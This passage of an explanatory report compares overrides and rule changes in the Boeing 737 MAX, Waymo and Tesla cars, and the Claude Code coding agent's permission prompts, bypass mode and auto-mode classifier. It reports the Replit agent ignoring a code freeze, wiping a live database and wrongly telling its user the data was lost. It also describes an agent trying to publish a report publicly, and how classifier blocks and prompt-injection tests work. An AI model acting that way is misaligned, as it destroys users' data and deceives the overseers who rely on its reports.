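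The congressional investigation reached a similar conclusion. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists what Boeing expected of pilots unfamiliar with MCAS among the company's faulty assumptions. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee also found a "culture of concealment" that kept information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its harsher language might call for caution, but Boeing's admissions to the Justice Department support the finding that information was kept from the FAA's training group.

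The Ethiopian crash is harder to judge because that crew had the directive and used the cutout switches. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it played a central part, but objected that the final report neglected the crew's mistakes, including leaving the engines at high power. Both points can be true. Better speed control might have kept the hand wheel usable, but the directive did not make clear how important speed control was.

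Knowing about MCAS would have given the Lion Air pilots an explanation for the recurring movement and a reason to use the cutout switches, though it would not have guaranteed that either crew survived. Even pilots who knew the procedure would not have learned from the notice why the steps should be done in a particular order.

### The redesign and the new training

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. FAA (2021) divides the problems into seven safety issues. The first five were closely connected with MCAS and what pilots could see of it:

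| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One sensor could trigger MCAS | Both sensors must agree |
| Repetition | MCAS could start again and again | One activation per event |
| Authority | Repeated movements could overpower the column | Pilots can always overcome the movement with the column |
| Crew response | Manual and training omitted MCAS | Revised procedures and simulator training |
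| Sensor disagreement alert | Missing on many aircraft | Working on every aircraft |

Boeing announced the three changes to MCAS in its response to the Indonesian report. MCAS now switches off when its two sensors disagree, because comparing them does not show which is right. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX safely without MCAS. The limit on its authority is the more important protection, since it still works if both sensors are wrong in the same way. The limit also gives pilots the kind of control Boeing had promised in its philosophy, because they can now counteract MCAS just by pulling on the column.

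The FAA made the new software compulsory in November 2020, in a directive that replaced the one from 2018 (FAA, 2020). Airlines also had to revise their manuals, reroute some of the stabiliser's wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft carried passengers again.

In September 2020, authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London for a separate review of Boeing's proposed training, according to Good Morning America (2020). The FAA then required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid. Pilots now see MCAS operate, practise a take-off with a false angle-of-attack reading and the alarms it causes, and practise turning the hand wheel. Under the revised procedure, they must relieve the force on the column with electric trim before using the cutout switches.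 The procedure also includes an explanation that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn.

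## Driving rules in automated cars, their overrides and their software updates

An automated car follows driving rules that its provider has written into the software, such as coming to a full stop at a stop sign. The provider can change these rules "over the air", by sending new software to cars already on the road. Pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the redesigned 737 MAX, but drivers normally get no training when an update changes how their car behaves.

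In an assisted car, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driverless car has no such driver, so only its passengers and the employees who support the fleet remotely might override one of its rules.

### What drivers, passengers and remote staff can do

The driver of an assisted car has both types of override and needs no one's approval to use either. Braking stops something the software was about to do, and pressing the accelerator can allow something it was preventing.

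Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator to study when drivers intervened without a request from the system. The automated car overtook a parked vehicle on a two-lane street with oncoming traffic. The researchers warn that these interventions could make automated driving less safe. For example, a driver who brakes halfway through overtaking may leave the car in the path of an oncoming one.

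Passengers in driverless cars can do much less. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, bars them from the driver's seat and from touching the steering wheel, according to the blog post *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends giving passengers a way to interrupt a trip when they believe there is an emergency. The recommendation does not cover making the car do something its rules forbid. AVSC (2020) also acknowledges that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against the unexpected results of using it in traffic.

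Employees can give a driverless car "remote assistance", which the engineering body SAE defines as information or advice from a person elsewhere, but they don't steer it. The car's own software still controls whether it moves, so it can in principle reject the advice. This protects people only if the software has data suggesting the advice may be wrong and acts on it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

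On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the American transport accident investigators, describes how the car then passed the bus.

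The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

The employee only answered a question of fact, but the answer worked as a release override. The exchange the investigators described included no request for permission to pass a school bus. A question such as "May I pass this vehicle, which may be a school bus loading children?" would have made the consequence clear.

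The software could also have accepted a "yes" from one person but required stronger evidence for a "no", such as a second employee's answer or a clear camera view of folded stop arms. This would make sense because a wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have briefly held up an empty car. The investigators have not yet explained why the employee answered "No" or how the software weighed the reply.

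### When passengers should have an override

Passengers might have good reasons to overrule a driverless car. They might need to escape a fire in the cabin or a threatening fellow passenger, or want the car to run a red light because someone is trying to break in. In a wildfire, a car programmed not to enter heavy smoke could trap its passengers in a burning town.

Some passengers would misuse the same control, for instance to block traffic or to get out on a bridge with no footpath. A child riding alone might try to leave the car on a motorway to avoid school.

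A release override for passengers is justified if four premises hold:

1. The passenger probably knows something relevant that the car does not.
2. The danger from a wrong decision falls mainly on the passenger and not on people outside.
3. The passenger can judge the danger and is willing to accept responsibility for the decision.
4. Waiting for someone else to decide would be more dangerous than the risk of a mistake.

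Most of these premises hold in the burning town. The passenger may have seen the flames or received an order to evacuate. Remote staff could be dealing with hundreds of similar calls, and the phone network might fail. The second premise holds only partly, since a car in thick smoke could hit a pedestrian or block a fire engine. The best design would lift the rule about smoke, keep the car's speed low and leave its collision avoidance on.

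For almost any release, the third premise doesn't hold for an eight-year-old riding alone. It may not hold for a drunk adult either, even one with a driving licence. The provider could require a sober, licensed driver on every trip, but the car would then be useless to many of the people it could help most, including those who can't drive.

An override that lets passengers stop the car is easier to justify, because the car can choose a safe place to pull over before it unlocks the doors. A 14-year-old who sees floodwater ahead should be able to stop the car, and so should a younger child in a car filling with smoke. If a child wants to get out but there is no emergency, the car could pull over and connect the child to a remote employee before opening the doors. Staff would have to answer quickly, which may be hard to guarantee at busy times such as New Year's Eve.

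The threatened passenger at the red light is a harder case. The first and fourth premises hold, but driving off could injure a pedestrian or the attacker. A human driver makes that choice and is responsible for it. A car could reasonably accept the passenger's order to leave if it can find a clear path, but it shouldn't accept an order to drive through people.

Providers can also write exceptions into the rules in advance. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, discuss what would allow automated cars to break traffic rules to reduce risk, such as by speeding or mounting the pavement. Engineers can test such exceptions before anyone needs them, but they can't foresee every emergency. Tesla wrote an exception for stop signs as a matter of driving style.

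### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla sent an assisted-driving program called Full Self-Driving Beta to a limited group of owners. It included a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction must stop, without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that Tesla submitted to the American road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for this:

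1. The owner's profile settings had to enable the function.
2. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop.
3. Its speed had to be below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It had to detect no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had to have sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

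If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021) describes three new driving profiles that owners could choose from, "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive", which affected following distance, lane changes and the response to yellow lights. According to InsideEVs, both Average and Assertive also allowed rolling stops. TechSpot noted that the description of Assertive mentioned rolling stops but not when the car would make them.

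Choosing a profile bypassed the full-stop rule at every qualifying junction until the owner changed the setting. It was also a poor way to obtain consent, because an owner who chose Assertive for quicker lane changes got rolling stops as well. The profiles arrived a year after the rolling-stop function, and Tesla's recall report doesn't explain how owners controlled the function before then. Lambert writes in *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* that the function went mostly unnoticed when it first appeared.

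Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from the function. Although its seven conditions look cautious, two of them relied on the car to detect other road users, and a full stop matters most when the car has failed to detect someone. The owner also accepted a risk on behalf of pedestrians, which Slavkovik and colleagues would not allow.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. These dates suggest that NHTSA's concerns prompted the recall, although Tesla's public notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes it as proactive. The recall covered all 53,822 cars with the software, whichever profile their owners had chosen. It classed a deliberate design choice as a safety defect, although nothing had malfunctioned.

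In early February, Tesla began using an over-the-air update to remove the function that let its cars roll through stop signs automatically. Drivers could still override the car and roll through by pressing the accelerator, but they had to decide to do so at each junction.

### What Tesla told its owners

According to Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022*, Tesla sent letters to owners on 28 March 2022, more than a month after it started sending the update. The letter, *Important Safety Recall*, told owners whose cars already had the new software that they could disregard it.

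| What a driver needs to know | What the letter contained |
|---|---|
| What did the car do before? | It could pass all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph under "certain conditions" |
| Did my own settings allow this? | Nothing about profiles |
| What will the car do now? | Only that Tesla had disabled the function |
| Has my car changed yet? | Clear steps for checking the software version |
| Should I drive differently? | Nothing |

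The letter worked well for getting the update installed but was less useful to someone supervising the car. Tesla had already published the seven conditions on its website and could have included them in the letter.

This change was fairly safe to miss, since a driver who didn't know about it would only find the car stopping more often. Not knowing was riskier in 2020, when a driver who expected a full stop might have been slow to brake for a cyclist the car had not detected. Owners received a letter under the recall procedure when Tesla removed the function, but the procedure did not apply when Tesla introduced it.

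Release notes, which describe an update on the car's screen, can reach drivers sooner, but they are useful only if drivers can understand them. In 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the same program could behave unsafely around junctions (Fortune, 2023). NHTSA had asked for the recall, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*.

The first item in Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes a change to yellow-light decisions, which the software now models as a "tradeoff framework" that considers braking, timing and distance. A driver can't tell from this whether the car will stop at more yellow lights or fewer. If it stops at more, a better note would have been: "Your car may now brake at yellow lights it used to drive through. Watch for traffic close behind you."

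### Duties under UN Regulation 156

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards. The United States is not a party to that agreement, so the regulation did not govern Tesla's American recalls.

Manufacturers must record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed its tests. For updates sent over the air, the regulation also lists information for the vehicle's user. Before the update, this covers:

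- its purpose, which may include whether it is for a recall, safety or security
- any changes to the vehicle's functions
- how long it will take
- which functions may be unavailable in the meantime
- any instructions for carrying it out safely

After the update, the information covers whether it succeeded, what it changed and any related changes to the user manual.

This would have been an improvement on Tesla's letter, because the user could have learned about the change before the car behaved differently. But according to Zastrow's (2021) slides on the regulation, the requirement is that the user "is able to be informed", so a manufacturer could arguably comply by putting the information in a menu that few people open. The listed items also don't include a plain description of what the driver should now do, or a check that the driver has understood. One notice may cover a group of similar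 updates, which saves reading time but could make an important change easy to miss among minor ones.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, has since amended the regulation. The amendment concerns the numbers that identify a vehicle's software, according to *UN R156* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site also lists guidance on notifying users, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

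### Waymo's school-bus recall

A software update can also change a car's behaviour without anyone meaning to change a driving rule. This happened to Waymo in 2025, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains.

Waymo's cars were supposed to wait for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. They also had features to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus.

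Neither rule was new, so a notice listing changes to the driving rules might have contained nothing about buses. To find the problem before release, Waymo would have had to test how the new predictions affected the old rules.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and NHTSA opened an investigation that month. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that stopped the cars from prioritising avoiding obstruction over waiting for the bus. On 2 December, it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

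The recall required no letters to owners because Waymo owned all the cars. Children, parents and bus drivers most needed to know about the fault, but they don't get release notes, whereas 737 MAX pilots had a manual that could have mentioned MCAS.

Waymo wrote to Austin's school district on 5 November that updates were in place. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who counted five more violations after that letter. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since the rollout had only just begun. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least three incidents occurred after 17 November, which the unfinished rollout can't explain.

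By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and was again asking Waymo to stop operating when pupils were travelling. In Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine violations, the district itself urged bus drivers to take extra care.

The incident on 12 January helps explain why the update was not enough. That car stopped and waited for the bus, as the fix intended, and moved only after the remote employee gave it a wrong answer. Waymo would have had to improve its remote assistance as well as its software. The letter to the district would have been more useful if it had given the date by which every car would have the fix and the situations in which a car might still pass a bus.

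### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", submit to safety audits, monitor performance continuously and record safety data. The rules don't cover assisted systems, so they would not apply to a function like Tesla's rolling stop in a car that a driver must supervise.

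The Forum approved identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. Each country must put the rules into effect through its own regulations, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

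Draft Regulation 185, the version of the rules under the 1958 Agreement, is not yet in force, although news reports described the rules as adopted. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect, probably at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The draft refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal for its next version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal asks for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, which would help establish whether a remote worker's answer, like the one in Austin, counts as advice or as a decision to let the car proceed.

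On 31 July 2026, the US agency NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agency plans to accept comments until July 2027.

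## Permission prompts and blocked commands in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that works on software by reading files, editing code and running commands on its user's computer. Some of those commands can delete data or change a live service. The driver of an assisted car has to notice a problem and step in. A coding agent can instead stop and ask its user before it acts, but it may ask hundreds of times a day.

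Anthropic, an AI company, publishes detailed documentation and some test results for its agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, the company changed Claude Code so that most subscribers' new sessions no longer prompt the user for permission before each command. A second AI model reviews the commands instead.

### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. In manual mode, the agent can read the project's code without asking, but Anthropic's documentation says it needs approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. When the agent tries to run the project's tests, a prompt shows the command. The developer can allow it once, allow it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse.

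Each prompt is a soft block, and a single "yes" is a release override. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a standing rule, which resembles an exemption except that users grant it to themselves.

Users can also write such rules in a settings file. A rule may cover one harmless command or almost everything the computer can do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were so broad that the prompts now gave little protection.

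The broad rules are understandable, because most prompts concern routine commands. Users approve 97% of the prompts, so a user who has stopped reading them will almost never notice a difference. As with the hospital alerts, this rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

### What bypass mode removes

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which switches off the prompts and safety checks so that commands run immediately. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, according to the same article.

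The first time someone runs the agent without permission checks, a warning asks them to accept responsibility for whatever it does. If they accept, later sessions skip the warning. One click can cover months of work on projects that didn't exist at the time, so it is even weaker evidence of informed consent than the signature Arkin's design requires before each mission.

A few protections remain in bypass mode. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a rule that forbids a command outright still blocks it, and tools for which an organisation requires approval still bring up a prompt. A command that would delete the user's whole home directory normally brings up a prompt too. In the terminal, the program refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Refusal is the right default for an agent working unattended, although users can turn off this prompt too.

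Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's machine. A wrong command does little harm there if the environment is disposable. But many users evidently turned to bypass mode to stop the permission prompts.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which by Lemkin's account held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

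Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating each application's development database from its live one. It also announced a mode that would let users plan work with the agent without it changing any code.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The AI model received it along with everything else he had written, but the agent could still access the live database. The freeze was therefore an instruction, not a constraint in the sense used here, because nothing in the system could block an action that violated it.

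To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to remove the agent's permission to change the live database until Lemkin restored that permission. Separating the development and live databases achieves part of this, because an agent working on the development copy can damage only that copy.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews commands. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't send code to the shared repository, the classifier blocks attempts to do so until the user lifts the instruction. The agent's own judgement that a condition has been met doesn't lift the block.

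But the program doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads it in the conversation at each check, and it can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the command. A freeze that lasts for days belongs in such a rule, because an early message is most likely to be lost in a long project.

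### How auto mode decides

Auto mode began as an option for people who found the prompts tiresome. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview, and the company made it available to all users on 10 July. Each action goes through several steps:

1. The program applies the user's and the organisation's permission rules. These can forbid the action, allow it or require a prompt.
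2. If no rule settles the matter, reading files and editing files inside the project folder usually go ahead. Some files have extra protection, including the agent's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to a live service, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data outside the organisation. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

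Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original classifier as two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, in which the model reasons about the case before deciding. The company tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted:

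| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the wrong blocks but more than doubled the number of dangerous actions let through. Anthropic accepted this because people would go back to bypass mode if the tool wrongly blocked one harmless action in 12. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

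The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that the agent could not use them to get a command approved. Arkin's design applies the same principle by not allowing the robot to supply either key.

### Soft and hard denials

A user can clear most of the classifier's blocks, which Anthropic's configuration guide calls soft denials, by asking for the exact action. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a shared branch's history, but an instruction that names the operation and the branch does. The approval covers only that action unless the user extends it to future ones.

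The classifier sometimes gets this demanding test of consent wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Approving one action, for instance, does not authorise a similar one later.

Hard denials apply regardless of what the user says in the conversation. The built-in one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

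A hard denial therefore applies only in auto mode, and the user can get around it by running the command personally or leaving the mode. The extra step still has some value, because it makes the user act deliberately and leaves less doubt about who chose the action. Running the command personally lifts the constraint once, while leaving the mode also removes the classifier from every later action until the user switches back. Like the cutout switches on the 737 MAX, leaving the mode disables more than necessary.

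### When the classifier keeps blocking

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either limit.

The classifier's mistakes come in clusters. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems, such as which servers belong to it. If the mistakes were independent, the thresholds would rarely matter. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 wrong blocks, and the chance of any given three harmless actions in a row all being blocked would be about one in 16 million.

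Users may see the permission prompts that return after repeated blocks mostly when the classifier has blocked something harmless, which would teach them to approve. But the prompts are also meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. An organisation can reduce this conflict by listing its trusted systems in advance, which makes three blocks in a row a more reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

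Some agents run on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard. In the original design, the program ended such a run when it reached a threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't happen, but the agent continues the rest of its work.

A user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for another attempt. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 30 October 2026 the program has rejected the approval if the user can't read the whole command, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

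Other developers have built comparable systems. OpenAI's Codex has an "Auto-review" mode. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), YoloFS doesn't block anything, but it summarises the changes after every command and lets the agent reverse them.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before it changed the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people who approve commands by hand. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it could do no damage.

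The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them stopped the command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

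The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. In terms of the drone inequality, the testers overrode about 86% of the correct blocks.

The second column helps show whether a person should check the classifier's work. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it caught, or about 15%. They were therefore less useful on the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands looked harmless to people too. If users had reviewed everything that the classifier allowed, the combined total caught would have risen from 937 to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point, but nearly all the prompts would have remained.

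The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. This drop is better evidence than the 97% approval rate that people develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. Hospital researchers rarely have such a measurement for alert fatigue.

The evidence is imperfect because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood what the command did, and others may have assumed that a command in a study wouldn't be harmful.

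### How far to trust the result

Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published the result in an article announcing that product as the new default. An outside company ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which offers some protection against bias. But the article gives few details about who chose the dangerous commands or how.

The testers also had no stake in the code, whereas a developer working on a company's live system has a reason to read prompts more carefully and knows which folders matter. This probably made people look worse than they are. Knowing they were being watched could have made the testers look better, but it is hard to believe that this made up the difference.

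The study also measured only how often the classifier wrongly allowed a command, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks suggests that auto mode rarely blocks commands it should allow, but that figure comes from a different test of an earlier version on Anthropic's staff.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and writer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

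Those claims concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model in Codex's Auto-review mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks in bypass mode, which has no classifier, so the test can't show much about what auto mode added.

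Auto mode also did better in records of real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real users with something to lose, which answers one objection to the tester study. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

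The classifier is less reliable when it isn't clear what the user has authorised. An independent stress test from 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or scale wasn't. A much larger share of the unauthorised actions got through than the 17% in Anthropic's sample, partly because some were of types that never reach the classifier. The tasks were meant to be hard, so the result doesn't predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. It is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the classifier is better at identifying dangerous actions than at judging whether the user has consented to them.

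There is therefore good evidence that auto mode handles obviously dangerous commands better than developers who approve prompts out of habit, but little evidence about how it compares with an attentive developer who knows the system. Anthropic wrote that the original version of auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

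People may also be more useful at an earlier stage, when they review the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan simply because they don't like it, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, a plan arrives only once per task and is written in ordinary language, so users can judge it without working out what a long command will do.

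### The change of default in August 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. This was a constraint change for everyone on those plans who hadn't chosen a mode. The effect and the notice depended on the user:

| User | New sessions from 14 August | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| On one of these plans, with no chosen default | Auto mode | A message in the program |
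| On one of these plans, with another default | The chosen mode, unless the user agreed to switch | Possibly a single question |
| On a Team plan whose administrator had set a default | The administrator's choice | None needed |
| Enterprise customers and users through the API or cloud providers | Auto mode only by choice | A separate warning to Enterprise administrators before any later change |

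After the change, developers who had been approving each command lost a chance to refuse, while those with a rule that allowed any shell command gained a check, because auto mode sets such rules aside. Anthropic doesn't alter the settings file, and the rule applies again when the user leaves auto mode. This respects the user's choice, but anyone who reads the file while auto mode is on to find out what the agent may do will get the wrong answer.

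Anthropic's notice was better than Tesla's in two respects. It came before the change, and the program repeated it where users would encounter the new behaviour. The terminal shows the message once, at the top of the first affected session, and the VS Code editor version keeps it on screen until the user dismisses it. The terminal's status bar also always shows the current mode.

A week's notice is still short for someone on holiday or between projects, and a single line at the top of a terminal is easy to miss. The people most at risk were those who relied on the prompts to pause the agent. A developer might give it a vague instruction and go to make coffee, expecting to find it waiting for permission. After 14 August, the same developer could come back to find the job finished. The most useful notice for them would have been: "Claude no longer waits for you before most commands. Say now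 what it must not touch."

### The position since October

Auto mode has since spread well beyond the August plans. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

According to the current documentation, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. However, organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, and the terminal displays a notice saying so. Automated runs also start in manual mode by default in recent versions. Since nobody is there to answer prompts, the program refuses any action that needs approval unless the organisation has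 arranged for it in advance.

Anthropic publishes smaller changes in a dated changelog, which is more than most providers in the earlier cases offered, but the changelog is a poor way to learn that a constraint has changed. The entry for 9 November lists more than 20 changes. One lets add-ons written by Claude turn on without user approval in auto and bypass modes. A developer who needed to know this would have to find it among unrelated items, such as one about which typefaces make good defaults. Anthropic could list changes to permissions separately with little effort.

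### What the log records and what administrators can lock

Organisations can collect a record of permission decisions if they switch on the export. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the program records the time of each decision, the tool, whether the answer was yes or no, and where the answer came from. The log distinguishes a one-time "yes" from a standing one, and a refusal from a prompt that the user dismissed. It also records each change of mode, with the old mode, the new one and usually what triggered the switch, so a reviewer can work out how long someone spent in bypass mode.

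When a user approves a prompted action, the log records the approval, its time, and details that identify the user or account. It includes the text of the command only if the organisation has turned on extra detail, and it has no field for the user's reason. If the user approves an action from the list of recent blocks, the program sends the agent a message that it may try again, which leaves a record in the conversation.

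Automatic decisions are harder to reconstruct. The log uses a single category for decisions based on the user's settings, the company's policy or the current mode, so an investigator might learn that a harmful command ran without a prompt but not which of the three allowed it.

Little is lost by not recording a reason for each approval, because requiring one at every prompt would produce thousands of entries that say "needed for task". It would be more useful to ask for a reason only when someone approves an action that the classifier has blocked. These cases are rare, and the organisation could use them to find the classifier's mistakes.

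Administrators can lock much of the system through managed settings, which developers can't edit. They can:

- turn off auto mode or bypass mode for everyone
- set the mode in which sessions start
- forbid particular commands in every mode
- require a prompt for particular commands
- add rules to the classifier that developers can't remove

A developer can add personal exceptions to the classifier, and these can override the organisation's soft denials. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to put anything that must never happen on the list of forbidden commands, which the program checks before running the classifier. For the developer, that list is close to a hard constraint.

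Administrators also need their changes to reach work already in progress. Before version 2.1.251, a session already running when an administrator turned off auto mode kept using it until the session ended, which could be hours later for an agent on a long task. The session now leaves auto mode when the new setting arrives and displays a message that the settings have disabled auto mode.

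## Hidden restrictions, visible fallbacks and rule changes in AI models

The classifier in Claude Code checks commands before an agent runs them. Providers of AI models also use classifiers to check users' requests and the models' replies. When a classifier detects a restricted topic, the provider can refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model, or have the same model give a deliberately weaker answer.

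### Refusals, fallbacks and weakened answers

Suppose a PhD student asks a model why her code for training a small language model runs slowly on eight chips. The classifier mistakes this for work on a competing commercial model. What she can learn about the mistake depends on how the provider responds:

| Provider's response | What the student receives | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | That a rule stopped her request, and perhaps which one |
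| Visible fallback | A less capable model's answer, with a notice | That the answer may be worse than usual |
| Silent fallback | The same answer without a notice | Nothing, unless she checks which model replied |
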